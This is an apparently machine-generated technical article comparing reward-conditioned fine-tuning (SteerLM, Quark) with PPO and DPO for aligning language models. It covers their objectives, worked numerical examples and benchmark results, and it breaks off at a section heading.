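# Reward-conditioned fine-tuning compared with PPO and DPO for aligning language models

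## What are reward-conditioned fine-tuning, PPO and DPO?

Reward-conditioned fine-tuning, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are methods for aligning a language model, which means training it further so that its responses become more helpful, honest and harmless. All three learn from judgements by people or another model of how good a response is. PPO and DPO push the model towards the responses that the judges liked and away from the others. In reward-conditioned fine-tuning (conditioning, for short), the developer trains the model on good and bad responses alike, with each response's rating written into the training text as a label. When the model is in use, the developer puts the best label into the prompt.

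A language model needs such training because pretraining teaches it only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text that comes mostly from the web, where a question may well be followed by another question instead of an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the steps that most later work either follows or tries to shorten. The team at OpenAI fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on human demonstrations, trained a second model to predict human preferences, and used PPO to train the fine-tuned model to score well on the second, producing InstructGPT.

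### Supervised fine-tuning and its limit

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response with tokens $y_1, y_2$ and so on, and $p_\theta$ for the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. The loss, which is the quantity that training lowers, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

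where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so training raises the probability of the demonstrated text. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to label their data and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage.

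This loss does not measure the quality of a response. The model learns to copy every response in the dataset and learns nothing from those left out. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model ought to know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. The usual remedy is to filter the dataset. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang et al., 2023) reports that the developers of Guanaco 65B, an open chat model, kept only the top-rated response at each point of the conversations in their dataset. The model therefore learned nothing from the lower-rated responses, which could have taught it about common faults.

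### The reward model and PPO

People often find it easier to choose between two responses than to write a good one, and a choice also carries information about the worse response. A reward model turns such choices into a score. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a human verdict on which is better, and it usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical account of paired comparisons:

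$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. The judge is equally likely to pick either response when their scores are equal, and picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time when it leads by one point and 95% of the time when it leads by three. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every response for a prompt would leave these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts.

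PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means that it learns from the consequences of the model's own output. Rafailov and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the model's responses. The right-hand term is the KL penalty, a cost on the distance between the model's output distribution and that of the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before alignment (normally the SFT model). The number $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. Training repeats a short cycle:

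1. The current model samples a response to each prompt in a batch. These prompts need no human labels; the 31,000 that Ouyang and colleagues used had none.
2. The reward model scores each response.
3. The training program subtracts the KL penalty, $\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, from the score. If the model now gives a response twice the probability that the reference model gives it, the penalty is $0.69\beta$.
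4. PPO compares the outcome with an estimate made by a further network, the critic. Where a response did better than the estimate, the update raises the probability of its tokens, and where it did worse, the update lowers it. A limit on the size of each change keeps the model from lurching.

Reinforcement learning is used because text consists of discrete word choices. A reward model scores a finished response, but gradients cannot pass from that score back through those choices, so ordinary gradient descent does not apply directly.

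The KL penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy (the reinforcement learning term for the model in training) could drift to text that scores well for bad reasons. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, which describes NVIDIA's alignment software, say that training would otherwise exploit "blind spots" in the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximize the score would settle on a single high-scoring answer. The penalty can be weak. For a PPO run on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Shen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.003, so one point of reward offsets a log ratio of about 333, summed over all the tokens of a response.

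PPO therefore runs four models at once. Shen and colleagues list the actor (the model in training), the frozen reference model that supplies the KL penalty, the critic and the frozen reward model. The other three can each be as large as the actor.

### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues devised DPO to optimize the same objective with no sampling during training and no separate reward model. They began from a known result: if the reward function were given, the best model under the KL-penalized objective would be

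$$p^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

This is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. Each response gains in proportion to the exponential of its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of the question for text. But the equation also runs backwards and gives the reward in terms of the best model:

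$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. The awkward $Z$ term is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the human preference that contains only the model and the reference model. With the trainable model $p_\theta$ in the place of $p^*$, and with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

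$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each ratio measures how much more probable a response has become since alignment began, and the loss falls when the preferred response's ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. At the first step the model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

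A DPO gradient step raises the log probability of $y_w$, lowers that of $y_l$, and weights both changes by the probability, under the model's current implicit scores, that the pair would be ranked in the wrong order. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can make the model's output degenerate. DPO has no separate KL penalty, and the constraint enters through the reference model inside the loss (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

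PPO is an online method because it learns from responses sampled from the current model. DPO in its original form is offline and learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, ideally generated by the reference model. When a developer uses a public dataset that another model generated, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the preferred responses and using the resulting model as the reference, so that it more closely resembles the model that generated the data. DPO training then needs only two full-size models, the one being trained and its frozen reference.

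### Conditioning

Conditioning goes back to the SFT loss and adds one item to what the model sees before it writes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,v)}\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})$$

The new item $v$ is the label. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the response given the prompt and the label, and the rest of the training, including the software, can stay the same as for SFT. Training uses no preference pairs or reference model.

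This loss lets the model learn from bad responses. For example, the model can learn a rude reply as an example of a reply with a high toxicity score. After training, the developer or the user writes the desired value, called the target label, into the prompt.

The best-known version for chat assistants is SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues developed at NVIDIA. It scores several attributes of a response separately instead of using a single reward. A text label lists the scores, as in `helpfulness:4,correctness:4,toxicity:0`, an example from Shen and colleagues that uses a scale from 0 to 4. The first step is to train an attribute prediction model, which serves as the reward model. Dong and colleagues trained theirs on Open Assistant, a public dataset of 48,800 conversations in which volunteers had scored each response on 13 attributes. They kept seven of these, including quality, toxicity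 and humor, and converted the scores to whole numbers from 0 to 9. The predictor is also a language model. Given a prompt and a response, it generates the label one value at a time.

Next, the predictor labels the data. Dong and colleagues used it even on Open Assistant, which already had human scores, because volunteers misread instructions and some graded more strictly than others. Using a single predictor makes the scores more consistent. The predictor also let them add HH-RLHF, a set of 348,600 conversations from the AI company Anthropic that records which responses people preferred but has no attribute scores.

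The next step is to fine-tune the model on the labelled data with the loss above. The label came after the response for the predictor, but now it goes between the marker that opens the assistant's turn and the first word of the response. The loss is computed only on the response.

An optional last step adds training data generated by the model itself. Dong and colleagues listed the combinations of attribute values that occurred in training, kept those with the top quality score, and had the fine-tuned model generate several responses per prompt, conditioned on labels drawn from that list. The predictor scored these responses, and a second round of fine-tuning used the predicted scores as labels instead of the requested ones. For example, if the requested quality was 9 but the predictor scored the response 6, it was labeled 6.

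Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, revised the recipe a month later. About 200 annotators in the United States rated each of 37,120 responses on its own, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues made the predictor a regression model that outputs the numbers directly, which worked better than having a language model write them. They dropped the optional sampling step because it brought minimal gains in early trials, and NVIDIA's tutorial for developers, *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, also leaves it out. The paper and the tutorial use the same target label, with quality, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity at 4, and toxicity, humor and creativity at 0.

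That target label is a stretch. The average response in the HelpSteer data scored 1.44 for complexity with a standard deviation of 0.82, so a request for 4 lies about three standard deviations above anything typical there. Conditioning relies on the model to generalize to the label it receives, and its loss contains no check that the response to a label of 4 would in fact earn a 4. For reinforcement learning at large, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a target far above the training data as a request for extrapolation, where the training objective no longer constrains the behaviour. Mildly ambitious labels are probably harmless. How ambitious is too ambitious, the loss cannot tell anyone. (SteerLM 2.0, which *HelpSteer2* introduced in 2024, trains the model to match its label more closely.)

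### One pass or many rounds

SteerLM without its last step is one-pass conditioning, in which the model trains on a fixed set of labelled responses written by other models or people. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes SteerLM as one large SFT run over existing datasets, followed by at most a single stage of sampling from the model. In iterative conditioning, the model instead trains in rounds, each on new responses sampled from its current version.

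The standard example of the iterative kind is Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, designed it to remove unwanted habits such as toxic or repetitive text from GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3. It begins with a pool of responses sampled from the original model and scored by a reward function. For toxicity that function was the Perspective API, a Google service that rates how offensive a comment is. Each round then has the same parts:

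1. Sort the whole pool by reward and cut it into equal parts, or quantiles (five in the toxicity experiments). Every quantile has its own reward token, a special symbol that serves as the label.
2. Train the model on samples from all quantiles, each with its reward token in the input.
3. Sample new responses with the top reward token in the input, score them and add them to the pool.

With $c_k$ for the token of quantile $k$, $\mathcal{D}^k$ for the responses in it and $p_0$ for the original model, the training objective is

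$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,c_k) - \beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t},c_k)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the conditioning loss with its sign reversed. The second is a KL penalty that Lu and colleagues took from PPO. They compute it exactly at every token, while PPO estimates it from the sampled response. To handle an erratic reward, they sort samples into quantiles instead of using a critic as PPO does.

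Quark's labels are relative to the current pool of responses, whereas a SteerLM helpfulness label of 4 means the same thing throughout training. Quark's top token marks the best fifth of the pool so far. As better responses arrive, an old one can drop into a lower quantile, and the top token comes to represent a higher standard. Requesting the top label also requires less extrapolation than with a fixed dataset, because the label stays close to what the model has recently produced. However, Quark has to sample and score responses throughout training, as PPO does. Any comparison between conditioning and PPO therefore depends heavily on which kind of conditioning the experimenters used.

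Reward conditioning was used to train simulated agents before it was applied to language models. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, observed that a mediocre attempt at a task is ideal training material for a policy whose goal is to match that attempt's reward. They used this idea to train simulated agents iteratively with supervised learning. In the same month, Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving rewards to a network as commands instead of predicting them as standard methods do. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) reported the experiments in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how the user sets the reward to its maximum at run time. The Decision Transformer (2021) used a transformer, the network design behind modern language models,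 and trained it on recorded sequences of states, actions and future rewards. The method is simpler for a chat response because there is one reward for the whole response and no later step to plan for.

### The yardsticks

Published comparisons of these methods lean on a few benchmarks, most of which use a strong language model as the judge.

| Yardstick | Prompts | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
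| MT-Bench | 80 questions with a follow-up each, from writing to coding | Mean score from 1 to 10, with GPT-4 as judge |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 805 instructions | Win rate against a GPT-4 Turbo model, with a statistical correction for differences in length |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult user requests from the Chatbot Arena website | Win rate against a fixed baseline model, with a GPT-4 model as judge |
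| TruthfulQA | 817 questions that invite common misconceptions | In its multiple-choice form, the share of probability that the model puts on true answers |
| GPT-4 win rate | Differs from paper to paper | Share of prompts on which GPT-4 prefers one system's response to another's |

GPT-4 tends to favour longer responses with more distinct words, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge may have helped their own model. The order in which GPT-4 receives two responses can also affect the result, so they averaged over both orders. Scores from different papers are not always comparable. For example, on MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, while Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo.

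## Do the three methods aim at the same model?

With unlimited data and perfect training, PPO and DPO produce the same model under two conditions, and reward conditioning produces a similar one. All three methods start from an existing distribution of responses and multiply each response's probability by a factor that increases with its quality. They differ in how steeply that factor increases, and conditioning also starts from a different distribution unless the developer prevents this.

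### What PPO and DPO converge to

The formula for $p^*$, the best model under PPO's objective, takes one line to prove. Write the reward as $\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$ and move it inside the logarithm of the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p^*)$$

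The term with $Z(x)$ does not depend on the model being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum only at $p^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference, a standard technique of Bayesian statistics. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior over responses and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood of some evidence that the response is good, which makes $p^*$ the posterior.

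DPO reaches $p^*$ by a different route. Its loss scores a prediction of which response the judge will prefer, and such a loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one for every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model both come from the strictly increasing function $\sigma$, so they can only match if

$$\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

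If the pairs link every response to every other, directly or through a chain of comparisons, this equation fixes all the ratios up to one constant per prompt. Requiring the probabilities to sum to one determines that constant, and the result is again $p^*$.

The argument that DPO and PPO aim at the same model requires the preference pairs to cover the possible outputs. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove that every model PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some models that minimize the DPO loss can't be reached by PPO. In their counterexample, the data compare only two of three responses, and a model that puts 90% of its probability on the third still minimizes the DPO loss.

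The claim that PPO and DPO share an optimum also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which preferences depend on a score for each response. No set of scores fits judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out that under Bradley–Terry the optimum of some of these objectives does not depend on which responses went into the pairs, but that this independence may not hold without the assumption. They work mainly with identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO that does not assume Bradley–Terry. They prove that, with this method, no fixed way of sampling the pairs guarantees that a response preferred to every other one in head-to-head comparisons gets the highest probability.

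### What conditioning converges to

Like any negative log-likelihood, the conditioning loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Write $a$ for the label that the user requests. The trained model then samples from the responses that carried the label $a$ in the data, in the proportions in which they occurred. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y\mid a,x) = \frac{P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)}{P(a\mid x)}$$

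Here $P(y\mid x)$ is the frequency of a response among the training responses to that prompt, $P(a\mid x,y)$ is the chance that this response earns the label, and $P(a\mid x)$ is the share of all those responses that earn it. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derived the formula for agents that learn from recorded behaviour, where the label is an episode's total reward, called the return. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same reweighting for several rewards at once.

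This has the same form as $p^*$, and the two are equal when the training responses came from the reference model, the reward is $\log P(a\mid x,y)$, and $\beta$ is 1. *BRAIn* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) trains a model towards a reward-conditioned posterior, defined as the distribution of responses given that the response is good, with the SFT model as the prior. It shows that under Bradley–Terry assumptions this posterior is PPO's optimum.

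Both requirements matter in practice. The responses in a SteerLM dataset come from volunteers and a mixture of other models, so one-pass conditioning reweights that mixture, not the developer's own SFT model. Because the reward is a logarithm, a response with a 1% chance of the top label has a reward of −4.6, one with a 50% chance has −0.69, one with a 90% chance has −0.11, and one certain to get it has 0. Conditioning therefore separates poor responses sharply from decent ones but barely separates very good responses from excellent ones. The scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model, by contrast, have no upper limit.

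The methods also differ when the model cannot match its target exactly, as is always the case in practice. PPO minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p^*)$, an average over the model's own responses, which heavily penalizes writing something the target makes improbable. Conditioning minimizes the KL divergence in the other direction, an average over the target's responses, which heavily penalizes leaving any of them out. So PPO tends to produce a model that is too narrow, and conditioning one that is too broad.

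### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model writes A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. Their chances of earning the top label are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7, so the best response is the least likely one. Multiplying each response's two probabilities gives 0.03, 0.06 and 0.07. Dividing these by their sum, 0.16, gives the conditioned model's probabilities, which are about 0.19, 0.375 and 0.44.

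C is now the most common response, but the model still writes one of the other two more than half the time. If the developer then samples new responses from this conditioned model, labels them and trains again on them alone, the prior is the output of the first round instead of the reference model, so each response's chance of the top label enters a second time. The products are $0.6\times0.05^2$, $0.3\times0.2^2$ and $0.1\times0.7^2$, which rescale to about 0.02, 0.19 and 0.78. Setting $\beta=0.5$ with the reward $\log P(a\mid x,y)$ also squares the chance, and in general $k$ rounds in total match $\beta=1/k$.

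| Model | A | B | C | Share of responses that earn the top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.16 |
| PPO or DPO at $\beta=2$ | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.238 | 0.26 |
| One round of conditioning, or $\beta=1$ | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.39 |
| Two rounds on fresh samples, or $\beta=0.5$ | 0.024 | 0.192 | 0.784 | 0.59 |
| Four rounds on fresh samples, or $\beta=0.25$ | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.69 |

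With PPO and DPO, the developer can target any row of this table directly by choosing $\beta$. With conditioning, the developer can sharpen the model only through whole rounds of sampling, labelling and training. Quark's rounds sharpen it somewhat less than the table suggests, because its pool keeps the old samples. If half the pool in the second round still came from the reference model, the example would end at about 0.07, 0.25 and 0.68. Quark's KL penalty reduces the sharpening further, while the rising standard for its top reward token increases it.

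Sharpening can also go too far. Chen and colleagues analyse preference training in which each round's model supplies the samples and reference for the next. When the updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current model, the policy can collapse onto a few extreme responses, and if the judges' preferences form a cycle, it can oscillate without converging.

In practice, $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from its starting point less exactly than the table implies. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same very weak KL penalty as Shen and colleagues ($\beta = 0.003$) for a PPO run on Llama 3 70B. Stopping after 64 steps probably did more than $\beta$ to keep the model close to its starting point. DPO has a related problem. If each pair has only one preference label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected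 responses widens, so it has no minimum. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the rewards implied by a DPO model do grow towards infinity.

In the row for $\beta=2$, C is by far the best response but still the least likely, because the penalty for leaving the reference model outweighs the reward. Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that in such cases DPO and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family that includes PPO) optimize fundamentally different objectives. Their own equations do not support this when Bradley–Terry data is unlimited. For either method, the log-probability gap between two responses at the optimum is the reference model's gap plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$, so DPO also reaches 0.381, 0.381 and 0.238. They are right on the narrower point that a falling DPO loss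 shows the preferred response becoming more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model, even though it may still be the less likely of the two.

### The limit on one round

One round of conditioning has a limit that PPO and DPO lack. A chance cannot exceed 1, so

$$\log\frac{P(y\mid a,x)}{P(y\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(a\mid x,y)}{P(a\mid x)} \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{P(a\mid x)}$$

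Conditioning on label $a$ can make a response at most $1/P(a\mid x)$ times as probable as it was in the training data. In the example, 16% of the reference model's responses earn the top label, so the limit is 6.25 times, and C becomes 4.4 times as probable. With Quark's five quantiles, if one in five responses to a prompt earns the top token, a response can become at most 5 times as probable per round. The KL divergence between the conditioned model and its training distribution is at most $\log(1/P(a\mid x))$.

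A rarer label raises the limit, but it also leaves the model fewer examples from which to learn what the label means. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the loss of reward from imperfect training. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound reduces to $\sqrt{2L}/P(a\mid x)$, where $L$ is the remaining training error. A training error that can lower the reward by at most 0.05 when half the responses earn the label can lower it by up to 0.25 when one in ten does. If no response in the data earned the label, $P(a\mid x)$ is zero and the bound is undefined.

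### Conditioning and filtering

If the labels have no noise, a response either always earns the top label or never does, so $P(a\mid x,y)$ is 1 or 0. The conditioned model's target is then the training distribution with the bad responses removed and the rest scaled up. Filtered SFT, which trains only on the top responses without showing the model their labels, has the same target. The two targets also match when the labels are noisy, as long as the filter uses the same labels, because the responses that pass the filter are by definition a sample from $P(y\mid a,x)$.

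With unlimited data, then, conditioning on the top label has no advantage over filtered SFT, which trains only on the responses with that label. Any advantage must come from what the model learns from poorer responses when data are limited. If a tenth of 100,000 responses earn the top label, filtered SFT trains on 10,000 responses, while conditioning trains on all 100,000. Being able to request other labels later is a separate benefit.

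Brandfonbrener and colleagues formally compare reward conditioning with a method that imitates only the best recorded episodes. Their error bounds for the two methods are essentially the same, except that the filtering method's sample shrinks to the fraction it keeps. They also note that a conditioned model has to learn how behaviour varies with the label, which is a harder function and may need a larger model. They expect conditioning to do better when poor episodes still contain useful information about the task. It is not obvious that this holds for chat, because a poor answer may contain correct facts and good sentences, but a pretrained language model has already seen a great many of those.

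### When the label rewards luck

Real labels are noisy, and noise can not only slow conditioning but also make the model favour a response with a lower average score. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with a single decision, which applies directly to a prompt and two responses. Suppose one response always scores 0.9, and the other scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A model conditioned on a score of 1 writes only the second response, because the first never scored 1, so its average score is 0.1 instead of 0.9. PPO with a reward model that predicts the average score would favour the first response.

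Requesting a reward of 0.9 would have solved the problem here, but in another of their cases no request works. A good response gets the top label 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a poor response gets it 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. The two are equally common among responses with the top label, so a model conditioned on that label picks the poor one half the time, however much data it has.

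Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) make the same criticism in *You Can't Count on Luck*, using a gambling game in which one action always pays 1 and another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. An agent conditioned on a payoff of 1 still gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. They prove that an agent trained this way can reliably reach a target only if the target does not depend on chance events outside the agent's control. They instead group episodes by behaviour and condition on each group's average return. This raised the score from 0.57 to 0.81 in the number puzzle 2048, where the best possible score is 1, and from 0.8 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent.

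Brandfonbrener and colleagues need three assumptions to guarantee a near-optimal policy: the target return occurs in the data, the environment is nearly deterministic, and the target is updated consistently as rewards come in. An assistant that writes one response to one prompt and receives one reward satisfies the third automatically. Nothing random happens in the environment during the response either, since every token appears as the model wrote it, so the uncertainty is in the label. If $\epsilon$ is the chance that a response's label deviates from its usual value, and $P(a\mid x)$ is the share of responses to prompt $x$ that earn the target label $a$, their guarantee for one decision is a shortfall of at most $\epsilon\,(1/P(a\mid x)+2)$ on a scale from 0 to 1. With 5% noise, the bound is 0.35 for a label that one response in five earns. For a label that one in fifty earns, it is 2.6,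 which is uninformative because the shortfall cannot exceed 1.

Label noise of this kind is common. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. After they improved their initial collection process, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness, but only from 0.293 to 0.416 for complexity.

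SteerLM reduces the effect of a single lucky rating by replacing the raters' scores with those of an attribute predictor. A predictor trained to minimize squared error, as in *HelpSteer2*, estimates the average score that raters would give, and conditioning on an average is close to what Paster and colleagues recommend. The predictor can still make mistakes, and training can't distinguish a response that it overrates from a good one, a weakness that PPO shares.

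Another well-known failure of conditioned agents does not carry over to single text responses. These agents generally cannot combine the good first half of one recorded episode with the good second half of another, a skill reinforcement learning practitioners call stitching. Methods that learn a value for each situation can do this when the two episodes pass through a common situation. In text, the situation is everything written so far, so two responses that have diverged never share a situation again, and stitching is possible only through generalization. Conversations differ from single responses because they involve chance, as Paster and colleagues note, and a rating for a whole conversation depends partly on what the user happened to say.

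### SteerLM 2.0

The original SteerLM learns its target only implicitly, from the frequencies in its training data. *HelpSteer2*, by Wang and colleagues, introduced SteerLM 2.0, which trains towards an explicit target, $P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)$ rescaled to sum to one. The prior $P(y\mid x)$ is a separate SFT model trained on Daring Anteater, a mostly synthetic set of 100,000 conversations. The likelihood $P(a\mid x,y)$ comes from a reward model built on Llama 3 70B, which predicts the five HelpSteer attributes.

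That reward model outputs a plain number for each attribute, such as 3.2 for helpfulness, but the formula needs a probability. Wang and colleagues get one from the Beta distribution, a bell-like curve on the interval from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. They divide the score by 4 to get $r$ and set the parameters to $24r$ and $24-24r$, which puts the curve's mean at $r$. They chose the total of 24 to match the spread of the real ratings. For a score of 3.2, $r$ is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.08, or about a third of a point on the original scale. They then divide the interval into one bin per label, and the area under the curve over each bin is that label's probability. For a score of 3.2, most of the probability falls on 3 and 4.

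Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The original SteerLM model $Q'$ writes ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, always conditioned on the same label. Helpfulness, correctness and coherence are at 4. Complexity and verbosity are at 2, because the *HelpSteer2* responses were about three times as long as the earlier ones and a request for 4 gave worse results.
2. For each response the developer stores three log probabilities. According to NVIDIA's *SteerLM 2.0*, a guide for developers, these are the reward model's for the label, the SFT model's for the response, and $Q'$'s for the response.
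3. Each response gets an importance weight, which corrects for the fact that $Q'$ wrote the samples and the target did not:

$$w_i = \frac{P(a\mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i\mid x)}{Q'(y_i\mid a,x)}, \qquad w_i' = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

4. Each response also gets a baseline, computed from the model in training, $Q_\theta$, which starts as a copy of $Q'$:

$$b_i = \frac{Q_\theta(y_i\mid a,x)}{Q'(y_i\mid a,x)}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

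5. The update raises the log probability of each response in proportion to $w_i'-b_i'$, and lowers it where that difference is negative.

The baseline comes from *BRAIn*. All the weights $w_i'$ are positive, so without a baseline every update would push up the probability of every sampled response, including the bad ones. Subtracting the baseline is valid because the average gradient of a model's log probability over its own samples is zero.

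In the three-response example, suppose that $Q'$ generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that the sample contains one of each. The weights are 0.03/0.3, 0.06/0.4 and 0.07/0.3, or about 0.21, 0.31 and 0.48 after normalization. At the start $Q_\theta$ equals $Q'$, so each baseline is one third. Subtracting the baselines from the weights gives −0.13, −0.02 and +0.15, so the update moves probability from A, and a little from B, to C. Pandey and colleagues prove that the divergence this update minimizes is zero only when the model equals the target. They also show that a version of DPO that uses samples from the SFT model and a reward model as judge is a special case of their objective.

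For real responses the weights are harder to control. A log probability is a sum over hundreds of tokens, so a difference of only 0.02 per token between the SFT model and $Q'$ adds up to 7 over 350 tokens, a factor of about 1,100 in probability. One response out of ten can have nearly all the weight.

Wang and colleagues ran the procedure twice, using the model from the first iteration as the new $Q'$ in the second. Unlike the second round of conditioning in the table, the second iteration does not change the target, because the prior is still the SFT model. The new $Q'$ appears only in the denominators of the weights and baselines, where it corrects for its own sampling. If $Q'$ already wrote A, B and C with the target's probabilities of 0.1875, 0.375 and 0.4375, every weight would be 0.16, every difference would be zero, and training would stop. A further iteration can therefore bring the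 model closer to the row for $\beta=1$ but never move it on to the row for $\beta=0.5$. The second iteration also changed little in practice, raising the MT-Bench score from 8.24 to 8.28.

A developer could sharpen the target itself by raising the likelihood to a power, as a smaller $\beta$ does, or by replacing the prior with the latest model after each round. Increasing the total of 24 in the Beta distribution would also sharpen it, since a narrower curve lowers the likelihood more when the predicted score is low, but the probabilities would then no longer match the spread of the human ratings.

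## Does conditioning make assistants as helpful as PPO or DPO?

In comparisons from 2023 and 2024, conditioned models scored about as well on helpfulness as PPO models that the same researchers trained. Comparisons with DPO gave mixed results. In the broadest one, on Llama 3 70B, conditioning scored higher on MT-Bench, and DPO scored higher on TruthfulQA and Arena-Hard. In an experiment with a simpler form of conditioning, DPO did clearly better at the larger model sizes. Most of the differences are small, and design flaws in several of the tests could have produced differences of that size.

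### One 8B model, five training methods

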